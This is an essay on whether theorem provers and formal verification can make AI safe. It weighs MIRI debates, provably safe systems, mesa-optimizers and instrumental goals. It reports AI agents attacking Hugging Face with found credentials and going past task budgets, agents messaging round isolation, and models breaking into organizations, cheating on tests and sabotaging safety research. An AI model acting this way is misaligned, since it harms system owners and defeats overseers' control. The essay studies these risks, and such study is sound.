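Bob's conclusion reflects a field in which researchers rarely know which theorem they want, but programmers often do know. Suppose engineers write a sandbox for running untrusted programs, and a formal statement that nothing inside it can read files outside it. If the verifier accepts the prover's proof, the engineers have avoided a lot of work. The original proofs for seL4, the verified core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code, or about two lines per person per working day.

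An output of 0 is less useful, because the statement might be false, the proof might be too hard, or the prover might be withholding it. But the engineers could ask for a proof that some 100-byte input breaks the sandbox. If one exists, they could ask whether there is such an input whose first bit is 0, then whether there is one whose first bit is 1, and repeat this for each later bit. With two questions per bit, they would find all 800 bits after at most 1,600 questions. If the sandbox had several flaws, the prover could influence which one the engineers found first, but it couldn't invent a flaw.

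So even Bob's "useless" machine would help people secure computers, including those that hold dangerous AI systems. His larger objection still stands, because secure computers in one laboratory don't stop another laboratory from building a dangerous AI, and people can't coordinate well enough to build only provability oracles. The claimed theorems from OpenAI's models in autumn 2026 also fit his view so far. The most striking ones concern prime numbers, fluid flow and how hard problems are to compute, and none would by itself help anyone make an AI safe.

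### Stating alignment as a theorem

In 2022, an anonymous reader proposed a more ambitious use in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, an online discussion of several AI risk debates, including the one between Ngo and Yudkowsky. The reader wanted to treat inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal it was trained for, as a mathematical problem. A prover could look for an optimizer that provably never creates other optimizers that work against its goal. The prover would not need any information about people or the universe.

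Yudkowsky replied that if people could state a theorem whose proof would save the world, they would be much closer to survival than they are, but that nothing works this way. Nate Soares of MIRI gave a fuller explanation. The reader had written an optimizer as a mathematical function:

(A → O) → A

The function receives a description of which outcome in O each action in A leads to, and it returns an action. Soares asked what a theorem about this function should claim. A function that compares all the actions and takes the best one already satisfies the claim that it picks the best action when the description is correct. A more practical theorem might claim that the function finds a good enough action with limited computing. People would still need a correct description, and Soares thought that producing one was a great deal of the work.

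He gave four reasons. Physicists don't yet know the complete laws of the universe. Even if they did, an optimizer would probably need a much coarser description. Working out the consequences of an action from that description is hard, and so is judging how good those consequences are. A proof that the factory's cooling design was the cheapest to meet its specification would not have prevented the trout from dying.

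Soares concluded that anyone able to write the theorem would probably know enough to build an aligned AI directly. He allowed that some simpler theorem might be all people still needed to take an action that would save the world, but he knew of nobody who had proposed one or seemed close to doing so.

Another reply asked the reader to state a theorem about an AI that must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world, inventing whatever technology it needs. The reply claimed that anyone who could state this theorem would have done "250% of the work required to align an AGI."

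That figure is a joke, but the example shows where the difficulty lies. Biologists could at least begin to define the strawberries by listing the type and position of each cell and allowing some margin of error. Defining "without destroying the world" would take either a list of everything that must survive or a rule that generates the list. A theorem that protected a thousand things would still allow the AI to destroy anything else. The theorem would also have to cover technology that the AI hadn't invented yet, so its model of physics would need to be accurate for machines that nobody had imagined.

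The reader conceded that the proposed theorem would produce the strawberries "almost certainly while destroying the world", but still considered it progress. Engineers don't know how to build an AI that reliably pursues any goal they choose, even making paperclips, and a theorem about the optimizer might solve that problem. This seems right, and Soares's objections don't refute it. But on its own, such a theorem would let people reliably give an AI a goal before they could state a safe one.

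Elsewhere in the discussion, someone suggested having an AI produce designs instead of theorems. It would learn to approximate the equations of quantum mechanics, then design tiny motors and logic gates that scored well according to those equations. Another commenter thought blueprints for such machines already existed and that the difficulty was assembling them. If so, a stronger search for designs would not solve the problem.

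### Twenty uses for a proof oracle

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* gives 20 uses for an imaginary "godlike" prover. Its writer had previously argued that formal proof is not a good route to alignment, and made the list after deciding that this was too strong. The prover takes a problem stated about as precisely as an Olympiad problem, translates it into formal language, proves it and writes a readable summary. It can also find an object with a given property. Commenters objected that a theorem prover normally receives a statement that is already formal, so the list assumed away most of the difficulty.

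| Proposed use | What people would have to define |
|---|---|
| Prove the Collatz conjecture | Almost nothing, because it is a short statement about whole numbers |
| Design encryption that quantum computers can't break | What an attacker can do and how much computing power it has |
| Find the trading program with the best returns on past data | Only past prices, although traders need to know about future ones |
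| Build an image generator that never reproduces its training images | How similar two images must be to count as the same |
| Build a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot | Helpful, harmless and honest |
| Solve alignment | Whether everyone now alive, simulated with unlimited time to study the resulting world, would call the AI aligned |

The trading program is easy to specify, but a strong search would find a program that had memorized the old prices. The encryption example has a different gap, because a proof about the cipher doesn't cover the people who use it. A commenter pointed out that an AI able to copy one person's brain could also read the memory of whoever that person had been writing to.

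For the last use, a commenter raised the problem of "siren worlds", which look good to anyone who inspects them but aren't. The writer replied that these are uncommon and appear only under intense optimization. But a godlike prover looking for a world that passes inspection would be optimizing intensely for exactly that.

The writer estimated that only two or three of the 20 uses would be practical with systems built before the "singularity", the point at which AI progress becomes explosive. The writer listed them only to refute the claim that provers would be no help at all, and two or three uses are enough for that.

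### Software that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed a much larger role for theorem proving. Their proposal relies on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. An untrusted AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification. The program runs only after a checker that the AI did not write has verified the proof. People control the specification, with help from AI, while AI discovers the methods, writes the code and finds the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the final programs will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Other AI tools would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

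The plan also needs hardware that won't run anything without a proof. Suppose terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and release it from drones. Under the plan, the design program, the computer chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating. This would answer Bob's objection, because people who built dangerous AI systems would have no chips to run them on. But it works only if governments make every supplier of powerful hardware comply. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug regulation, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically.

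They also argue that only a proof can guarantee safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they infer that a safety property without a proof must have some violation, which a powerful AI might find. This is correct in principle for a single finite machine, because a check of every state would itself be a proof. But a computer with one megabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 million states, so a system could be safe even if its shortest safety proof is too long for anyone to find. The argument is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that a system without a known proof has a flaw.

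Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that even the most powerful AI can't fake safety by proving something false. This is true of mathematics, but the software that checks proofs can have faults, and Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. Tegmark and Omohundro's preferred example of a checker, a program for a system called MetaMath, is only 300 lines long and so has fewer places for such faults.

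The specification can also be too weak. Tegmark and Omohundro say that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A login system meeting this specification would still have let in the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they had found working credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro also report that for 15 years the code that prevented an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". A proof that the missiles launched only with the correct code would not have revealed that the code was easy to guess.

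Several of their open problems involve more than software. One is to build sensors whose readings people can rely on, since an attacker might alter a camera's video. Another is to find sabotage in chips, such as a hidden component that stores charge whenever a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door. They also want provable rules for governance, because proofs about an AI would not stop the company that owned it from taking control of a government.

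### World models, specifications and verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what people are unsure about. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that holds within the world model.

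A safe theorem prover would help mainly with the verifier. The other two parts are close to the description that Soares said was missing, and they limit the final guarantee. If a proof shows that the chance of harm is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, we can be confident only that the risk is below about 1%. A stronger prover could lower the one-in-a-million bound but not the 1% chance of an omission.

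Dalrymple had sketched an earlier version under the name davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which other researchers wrote after discussions with him, concedes that the plan may seem extremely ambitious. The plan aims for an AI that would help people bring the period of greatest danger from AI to an ethical end. In March 2024, Dalrymple called his draft largely outdated and pointed readers to Safeguarded AI, the £59 million program he leads at ARIA, a British government research agency. The program aims to build "gatekeepers" for particular jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid, for which engineers already have good equations for how power flows. A gatekeeper would let an AI's decisions through only if they came with a proof that the risk was acceptable.

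### What verified software has delivered

Verification has worked best where both sides of the claim are formal. The C compiler CompCert translates code written by people into processor instructions, and it comes with a proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning. In 2011, a University of Utah team reported that randomly generated programs had exposed errors in every C compiler it tested, but CompCert's errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. The team spent about six years of processor time testing a later version and could not make it produce wrong code.

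Formal verification has also succeeded in cryptography. In 2025, Python's developers finished replacing the language's standard hashing code, which computes short fingerprints of data, with about 15,000 lines from a verified library. The proofs establish that the code computes the right function and that its running time doesn't leak secrets, but not that the function itself is hard to break. The evidence for that is still years of failed attempts to break it.

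The verified ZIP program that failed in 2026 shows how much depends on what a proof covers. One fault was in Lean's runtime and the other in code for reading archives, both outside the proof. Isolation has a similar limit. seL4 can guarantee that programs communicate only through permitted channels, but OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a package service that they were allowed to use.

| Use | What the proof can establish | What people must supply or assume |
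|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The translated program behaves like the original | Exact definitions of both languages, and a working processor |
| Cryptographic code | It computes the chosen function without leaking secrets through timing | A function that attackers can't break |
| Software isolation | Programs communicate only through permitted channels | A sensible list of channels, and a working processor |
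| Grid controller | Voltages stay within limits | A model of the equipment, the weather and demand |
| AI that gives advice | Only formal properties of the text | A model of how readers will respond, and a definition of harm |

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing the code and proving it correct. AI has since become much better at finding proofs, which could matter a great deal for the first three uses. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code. Proving it correct with the same effort per line as seL4 would take about 69,000 person-years, more than any organization could supply. A strong prover could do most of that work, but people would still have to decide what Linux is supposed to do.

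## Whether the danger lies in the amount of optimization or in its target

A prover strong enough to verify Linux would be an extremely powerful optimizer. On one view, this power would do no harm as long as the prover aimed only at proofs. On the opposing view, nobody could build such a prover without also giving it abilities that work outside mathematics, so the power itself is the danger.

### The argument from the target

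1. A system acquires instrumental goals, such as getting resources or staying switched on, only if it ranks states of the world, or ranks actions by their effects on the world.
2. A search for a checkable artifact ranks artifacts.
3. So a search for artifacts doesn't acquire those goals, however strong it is.

In 2021, Richard Ngo used a similar contrast between solving intellectual problems and achieving outcomes in the world, but he applied it to AI that does science as well as to provers.

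The conclusion covers only one kind of danger. A false proof that people trust can do harm even when no instrumental goals are involved, and so can a cooling system that kills a river's trout. Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that every output of an AI has effects in the world. That is true of all artifacts, but an artifact can have effects without being chosen for them. For example, a search that compares only texts may find a proof that changes the history of mathematics.

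### Lemmas as instrumental goals

A system can have instrumental goals even if its target is not in the real world. Jessica Taylor points out that an AI can weigh the consequences of its own thoughts. Nobody judges a formal proof by its effects in the world, but a mathematician looking for one considers which ideas are likely to help, and may also consider what will come of writing something down or talking to a colleague. Taylor expects that on hard enough problems a capable AI will do better if it plans its thinking, whether or not it also plans actions in the world.

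Suppose a prover has one hour left. If it attacks the theorem directly, it succeeds 30% of the time. It could instead spend 20 minutes on a lemma, a smaller result that would help. It has a 60% chance of proving the lemma, and if it does, a 70% chance of finishing in the remaining 40 minutes. If the lemma fails, 40 minutes of direct attack succeed 20% of the time. Starting with the lemma therefore succeeds with probability:

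0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50

The prover should try the lemma, but only as a step toward the theorem, which makes the lemma an instrumental goal. Yudkowsky likewise observed to Ngo that people doing mathematics want to prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones.

This goal is harmless because of the options the prover has. If the prover could also extend its time limit by ten hours and then succeed 90% of the time, the same calculation would favor the extension, because it treats lines of reasoning and actions on the computer alike. A better version of the premise is that a system's instrumental goals concern the things that its options can affect and that affect how it ranks those options.

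AlphaProof satisfies this version because people wrote its search program and its options are Lean tactics. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a strong mathematical AI would need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct its search, but that the framework might not need to reason about itself. He therefore thought it plausibly much easier to build a superhuman formal prover that was not an agent. The premise is less certain for a general model that decides for itself how to use its computing time, because its options may include anything the computer allows.

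### Judging actions by their properties

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, extends the argument to agents that act in the world. His essay responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives AI systems strange drives, and that a superintelligence pursuing them would destroy everything people value. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen if a system optimized very hard for long-term outcomes. He adds that even a system with perfect long-term values would have a reason to take over the world, since it could do more good in charge. He proposes avoiding building systems with motivations of this kind wherever possible.

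He would have an AI judge its possible actions by their properties, such as whether an action involves lying or follows the AI's instructions. An agent with such a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if it predicts that refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. An agent that wanted to minimize the number of lies would tell one lie to prevent five. It would also have a reason to gain power, so that it could prevent future lies. The rule-following agent has no such reason, because power would not make its present action more honest. In this respect its target resembles a formal property more than an outcome.

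Carlsmith also thinks such rules tolerate mistakes better. An image classifier with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still sort most photographs correctly, but if someone uses that concept to generate the most catlike image possible, the oddity may dominate the result. He imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The difference may never matter, just as two honest people can disagree about strange hypotheticals and still be trustworthy in everyday life.

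He concedes that people will want some AI systems to pursue long-term outcomes. An example is an instruction to make a lot of money over ten years without breaking the law. The legal limit then stands in the way of the profit, which creates two problems:

- The system may find a harmful plan that the rule doesn't cover. People who write about AI risk call this the nearest unblocked neighbor.
- The rule may have the wrong weight. If it counts for too little, a large enough profit outweighs it, and if it counts for too much, the system becomes too cautious to be useful.

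The cat comparison is weaker here. The photographs a classifier sorts usually weren't chosen to fool it. But a system looking for the most profitable plan its honesty rule permits will favor plans the rule wrongly permits, if those are more profitable. This is over-optimization of a proxy again, and it gets worse with more search. Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett's 2024 report on why advanced AI would probably be misaligned gives a chess example. Suppose training teaches an AlphaZero-style program to keep its bishops far apart, even when this hurts its chances of winning. The rule is only part of the network's guess about which moves look promising, so with enough search the program finds the winning moves anyway and stops following the rule.

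### Services instead of agents

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes a different way to have general ability without a general agent. Drexler looks at how people produce AI systems and at the services those systems provide by performing tasks, whereas most earlier studies of superintelligence were about a single mind that pursues goals rationally. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes a service as delivering bounded results for a specific task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. A service could be superintelligent at its own task and have no ability outside it.

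In Drexler's account, generality comes from the whole collection of services, including services that develop new ones. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he said that such a base of technology is not inherently an agent but can supply agents as products. On this view, developers could automate nearly all useful work without giving any one system a large goal. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes his claim that agents are not "a natural or necessary engine of progress."

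The essayist Gwern has argued that people will turn tools into agents. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to use its computing power, so it should learn faster and earn its owners more than a system that only gives advice. This argument is about incentives, and it doesn't show that a strong tool must have goals.

By 2026 the evidence supported parts of both views. Developers sold agents as products, as Drexler expected, and competed to make them more capable of working alone, as Gwern expected. But the limits that define a service have to be enforced. Each agent in the July attack on Hugging Face had a single assigned task and a fixed budget, yet hundreds of them pooled their work and used other people's servers.

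### The argument from the amount

1. Solutions to the hardest problems are very rare among the possibilities, so finding them takes strong optimization.
2. Finding them also takes general reasoning, because hard problems present obstacles that nobody foresaw.
3. A system with general reasoning can apply it to any goal, and training doesn't reliably determine which goal that will be.
4. So the more optimization a problem needs, the more dangerous any system that can solve it, whatever the problem is about.

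Yudkowsky made a version of this argument to Ngo in 2021. He said an "intellectual problem" is dangerous when solving it requires a powerful mind to think about subjects in which dangerous strategies are easy to find. Gillen and Barnett set out the steps in more detail for tasks on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer.

Rarity adds little to the argument, which depends on the claim about general reasoning. Finding a sudoku solution can take 162 bits of optimization, while finding a plan that only one in a million random plans would match takes 20, yet the sudoku program is less dangerous. It can discard possibilities using only the rules of sudoku, so it doesn't need to understand anything else.

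### Why hard problems call for search

Gillen and Barnett argue that a system can't solve a hard problem by memorizing plans. Suppose a project brings 30 surprises, each with two possible outcomes, and the right plan depends on all of them. Preparing a plan in advance for each of the 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, would be wasteful. A general method for working out what to do when a surprise arrives is more efficient. To use one, the system must be able to recognize success and search for actions that lead to it. Gillen and Barnett call such a system approximately consequentialist.

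They define the term using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells someone about another. Let a be the system's early actions, s the state of the world some time later, and g the system's internal representation of the outcome it wants. The goal is consequentialist if:

I(a ; g | s) ≤ ε

Here ε is a very small number. The formula means that once someone knows how things turned out, learning how the system got there tells them almost nothing more about whether it met its goal. A constraint c, such as "always act kindly", has the opposite pattern:

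I(s ; c | a, early states) ≤ ε

Once someone knows what the system did and what happened along the way, the final state adds almost no information about whether the system obeyed the constraint. Carlsmith draws this distinction between outcomes and the properties of actions.

By this definition, a search for a proof can be consequentialist. If a stands for the proof steps and s for the finished text, the proof's validity depends only on s. So Gillen and Barnett may be right that very hard mathematics requires goal-directed search. But in mathematics s contains only a text, while in cancer research it contains patients, laboratories and other people. The argument needs a further step to show that a system that steers its own proof would also steer events in the world.

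### From theorems to experiments

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed that step when they compared mathematics with science. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science is harder to make safe. People have to understand and judge scientific answers, whereas a machine can check a formal proof. The system has to form hypotheses about the real world, which requires it to model the world. It also usually has to plan experiments, which means searching for actions that will have particular effects.

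He allowed for an intermediate case, an AI that only analyzes data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. He thought this would be more dangerous than pure mathematics but maybe less so than active science. He objected that he knew of no way to protect the world using only that ability.

Ngo regarded both modeling the world and acting on it as matters of degree. He argued that physics equations are almost the same as mathematics problems, and that a scientist needs much less ability to influence the world than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the underlying ability. Making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would be almost as hard as making a hundred million, because both require the same knowledge.

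This example supports Yudkowsky's argument for tasks that need an ability the system doesn't yet have. It doesn't show that every scientific task needs the ability to plan in the world. A system can learn how proteins fold, for instance, from structures people have already measured. The example also doesn't show how much planning ability a system acquires when its training rewards only a little planning.

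### Whether general ability brings general goals

Yudkowsky's comparison between red cars and blue cars is also about ability. In it, an AI that has only driven red cars may never have driven a blue one or wanted to, but it would drive blue cars well if its thinking ever turned toward them. In the same way, an AI scientist might never have tried to manipulate anyone and still be good at it on the first attempt.

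Ngo thought training would leave more out. He suggested that people want power largely because their ancestors benefited from seeking it in their tribes, and a network trained on scientific questions has no such history. He thought an AI that had learned to run experiments lasting hours or days might reason very well over that period but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nothing in its training had rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky answered by citing a language model that, as he remembered it, had been trained to use about 380 tokens of preceding text and could then use about 4,000. Ngo found a tenfold extension unsurprising and conceded that a hundredfold one would probably happen eventually.

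Both sides expected some abilities to spread beyond the training task, but disagreed about how far. Ngo also warned of a bias opposite to the one Yudkowsky accused him of, in which people tend to treat two abilities as one when they don't know how they work. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that every thinking being can both see and hear.

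A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since provided a harder test than anything available in 2021. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20. He had produced it with Claude as 17 million lines of Lean code, and two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge directed the search toward certain ideas and Claude developed the arguments, but by the final stages Claude had far surpassed him, and he doesn't yet understand all of the proof. Several independent programs checked it, which matters because Lean's own kernel had accepted false proofs that summer.

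A general model did much of the work, which supports the claim that the hardest problems take general reasoning. But the result is also evidence against the claim that strong general reasoning makes a system dangerous. One reader of Gillen and Barnett's report pointed out that it listed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of the large-scale science they were worried about. The reader wrote that AI systems had now proved something harder and, as far as anyone could tell, had behaved well.

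The reader's point is fair, but it is weak evidence about what such a system would do with more freedom. A model that writes Lean code under a mathematician's direction may have few chances to do anything else, and Claude is unlike the machine in Minsky's story, whose only goal was to settle the conjecture. Claude models have shown dangerous abilities elsewhere, breaking into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations earlier in the year. General ability did carry over from one task to another, as Yudkowsky predicted, but the proof doesn't show what goals came with that ability.

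### Why training may not settle the goal

Gillen and Barnett expect training to produce bad goals because it responds only to behavior, and several different goals can produce the same behavior. They describe an AI that learns to solve puzzles and can hack the program that checks its solutions. Training penalizes hacking, and the AI stops. It may have learned not to want to hack the checker, or it may have learned a false belief, such as that hacking doesn't work. Either would stop the hacking during training, but an AI with the false belief would start again if it found out that hacking does work.

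This example matters for the argument from the target because the task is a search for checkable artifacts. The designers intended the score to rank solutions, but they can't tell from correct solutions alone whether the AI ranks them the same way.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a more general version of the problem. Training searches through possible settings of a network, and the network it finds may be a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned optimizer discussed in Demski's essay. The objective of that network's internal search may differ from the training objective.

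One example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things therefore earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the second agent will still navigate skillfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

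The argument from the target could fail if training a prover produced a learned optimizer, even if every reward came from an exact check. The outer search would still rank proofs, but the network inside it might rank other things, including states of the world. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about learned optimizers whose objectives and methods extend to the real world.

Taylor describes one way this might happen to an AI mathematician. Training might find an agent that values something abstract, such as elegance or the ability to do more, both in mathematics and outside it. This agent would prove theorems somewhat less well than one that cared only about theorems, but it might be simpler and therefore easier for training to find. She calls this speculative and gives a reason to doubt it. Training on short tasks tends to remove any behavior that sacrifices performance on the present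 task for some later benefit. AlphaProof's penalty for each proof step should also discourage such behavior, since a detour that served another goal would make the proof longer.

Hubinger and colleagues offered limited evidence in 2019 that training can produce an optimizer by accident. They cited TreeQN, a system that searches through possible futures inside its neural network, but its designers had built that search in. They also cited experiments in which recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, learned optimization algorithms. These examples show that a network can contain an optimizer, but not that ordinary training on some other task would accidentally produce one. The paper describes the conditions for this as very poorly understood. It also compares training with evolution, which produced human brains that pursue goals other than spreading genes, but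 adds that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny.

Later experiments found that rewarding a model for passing tests can change its behavior on other tasks. For example, the Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on code also sabotaged safety research. These results don't show that a model contains a learned optimizer. To show that, researchers would have to find a search process inside the network and work out what it ranks.

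### How target and amount combine

A simple model shows how both arguments can be partly right. Let w be the chance that a system ranks a plan to seize resources above its other options. Let r be the share of the plans it considers that would succeed in seizing them, and N the number of plans it considers. If each plan is an independent draw, then:

chance of seizing resources = w × (1 − (1 − r)ᴺ)

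The table takes r to be one in a million.

| Chance that the system prefers such a plan (w) | 1,000 plans considered | 10 million plans considered |
|---|---|---|
| 0, because it ranks only texts | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100, because of doubts about what training produced | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1, because it ranks outcomes without limits | 0.1% | Almost 100% |

Target and amount multiply in this model, so more search makes no difference if the target gives the system no reason to seize anything, and a bad target does little harm if the search never finds a way to act on it. Keeping a system away from networks and money reduces r, and if r is zero, so is the product. Carlsmith emphasizes this kind of restriction, especially for systems of moderate ability, and argues that safety doesn't have to come from motivation alone.

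The numbers are invented, and a planner that reasons about how to get resources would find a way much faster than one that draws plans at random. The model also leaves out false proofs and designs with harmful side effects. It is still useful for stating the disagreement, which is about whether w stays at or near zero as N grows. Supporters of the argument from the target think developers can keep it there. Supporters of the argument from the amount think w rises with N, because strong search requires a general system, and the goals of general systems are hard to control. If w does rise with N, choosing a harmless target at the start doesn't keep the system harmless as it gets stronger.

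Yudkowsky told Ngo that the AI most likely to kill people would be one that becomes more dangerous when someone increases a setting such as its search depth. KataGo and AlphaProof have such settings, and increasing them has only produced better moves and more proofs. So increasing them isn't dangerous in every system.

### A grid of cases

The grid sorts cases from earlier sections. The right-hand column includes systems that aim for a checker's verdict, because they also rank actions by their effects on the world.

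| | Target: an artifact | Target: an outcome or a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak search** | A sudoku program. It fills in a grid or fails. | A thermostat, or the robot that chooses the best of eight movements. Either can fail at its task or break something nearby. |
| **Strong search** | AlphaZero, AlphaTensor and AlphaProof. Their failures are lost games, missing proofs and wasted computing. **Disputed:** general models that prove theorems. | Minsky's imaginary machine, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. **Disputed:** agents that pursue outcomes within limits. |

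Not every case fits these categories neatly. Thompson's evolved circuit looks like an artifact, but its score came from a physical measurement. A system that writes plans produces text but ranks it by predicted results, so it belongs in the right-hand column even if it never acts. The random-plan argument concerns such systems, since on that argument the danger lies in the plan itself.

General models that prove theorems are a disputed case because they optimize over checkable artifacts only while someone uses them to write proofs. The best reply from those who think the danger lies in the target is that developers can build a prover, such as AlphaProof, whose only options are proof steps. Those who think it lies in the amount of optimization can reply that general models produced the results far beyond AlphaProof's. Neither side can settle the dispute until someone gives a specialized prover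 comparable resources.

Agents that pursue outcomes within limits are disputed because the evidence from OpenAI is mixed. The model attacked outside systems far less often when it ran with OpenAI's customer software and instructions, which supports Carlsmith's view that an agent can pursue an assigned goal and still reject forbidden ways of reaching it. He also doesn't require every copy of a model to behave, because he expects people to be able to use the many others to deal with a few that misbehave.

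His critics can point out that many agents in the July attack recognized the limit and gave it too little weight. Even a hundredfold drop would have left about seven attackers, and it took only one agent to find the credentials that let the attack begin. None of the other copies alerted a person. But those agents were running without the customer instructions, and nobody has reported whether agents that had them would alert a person.
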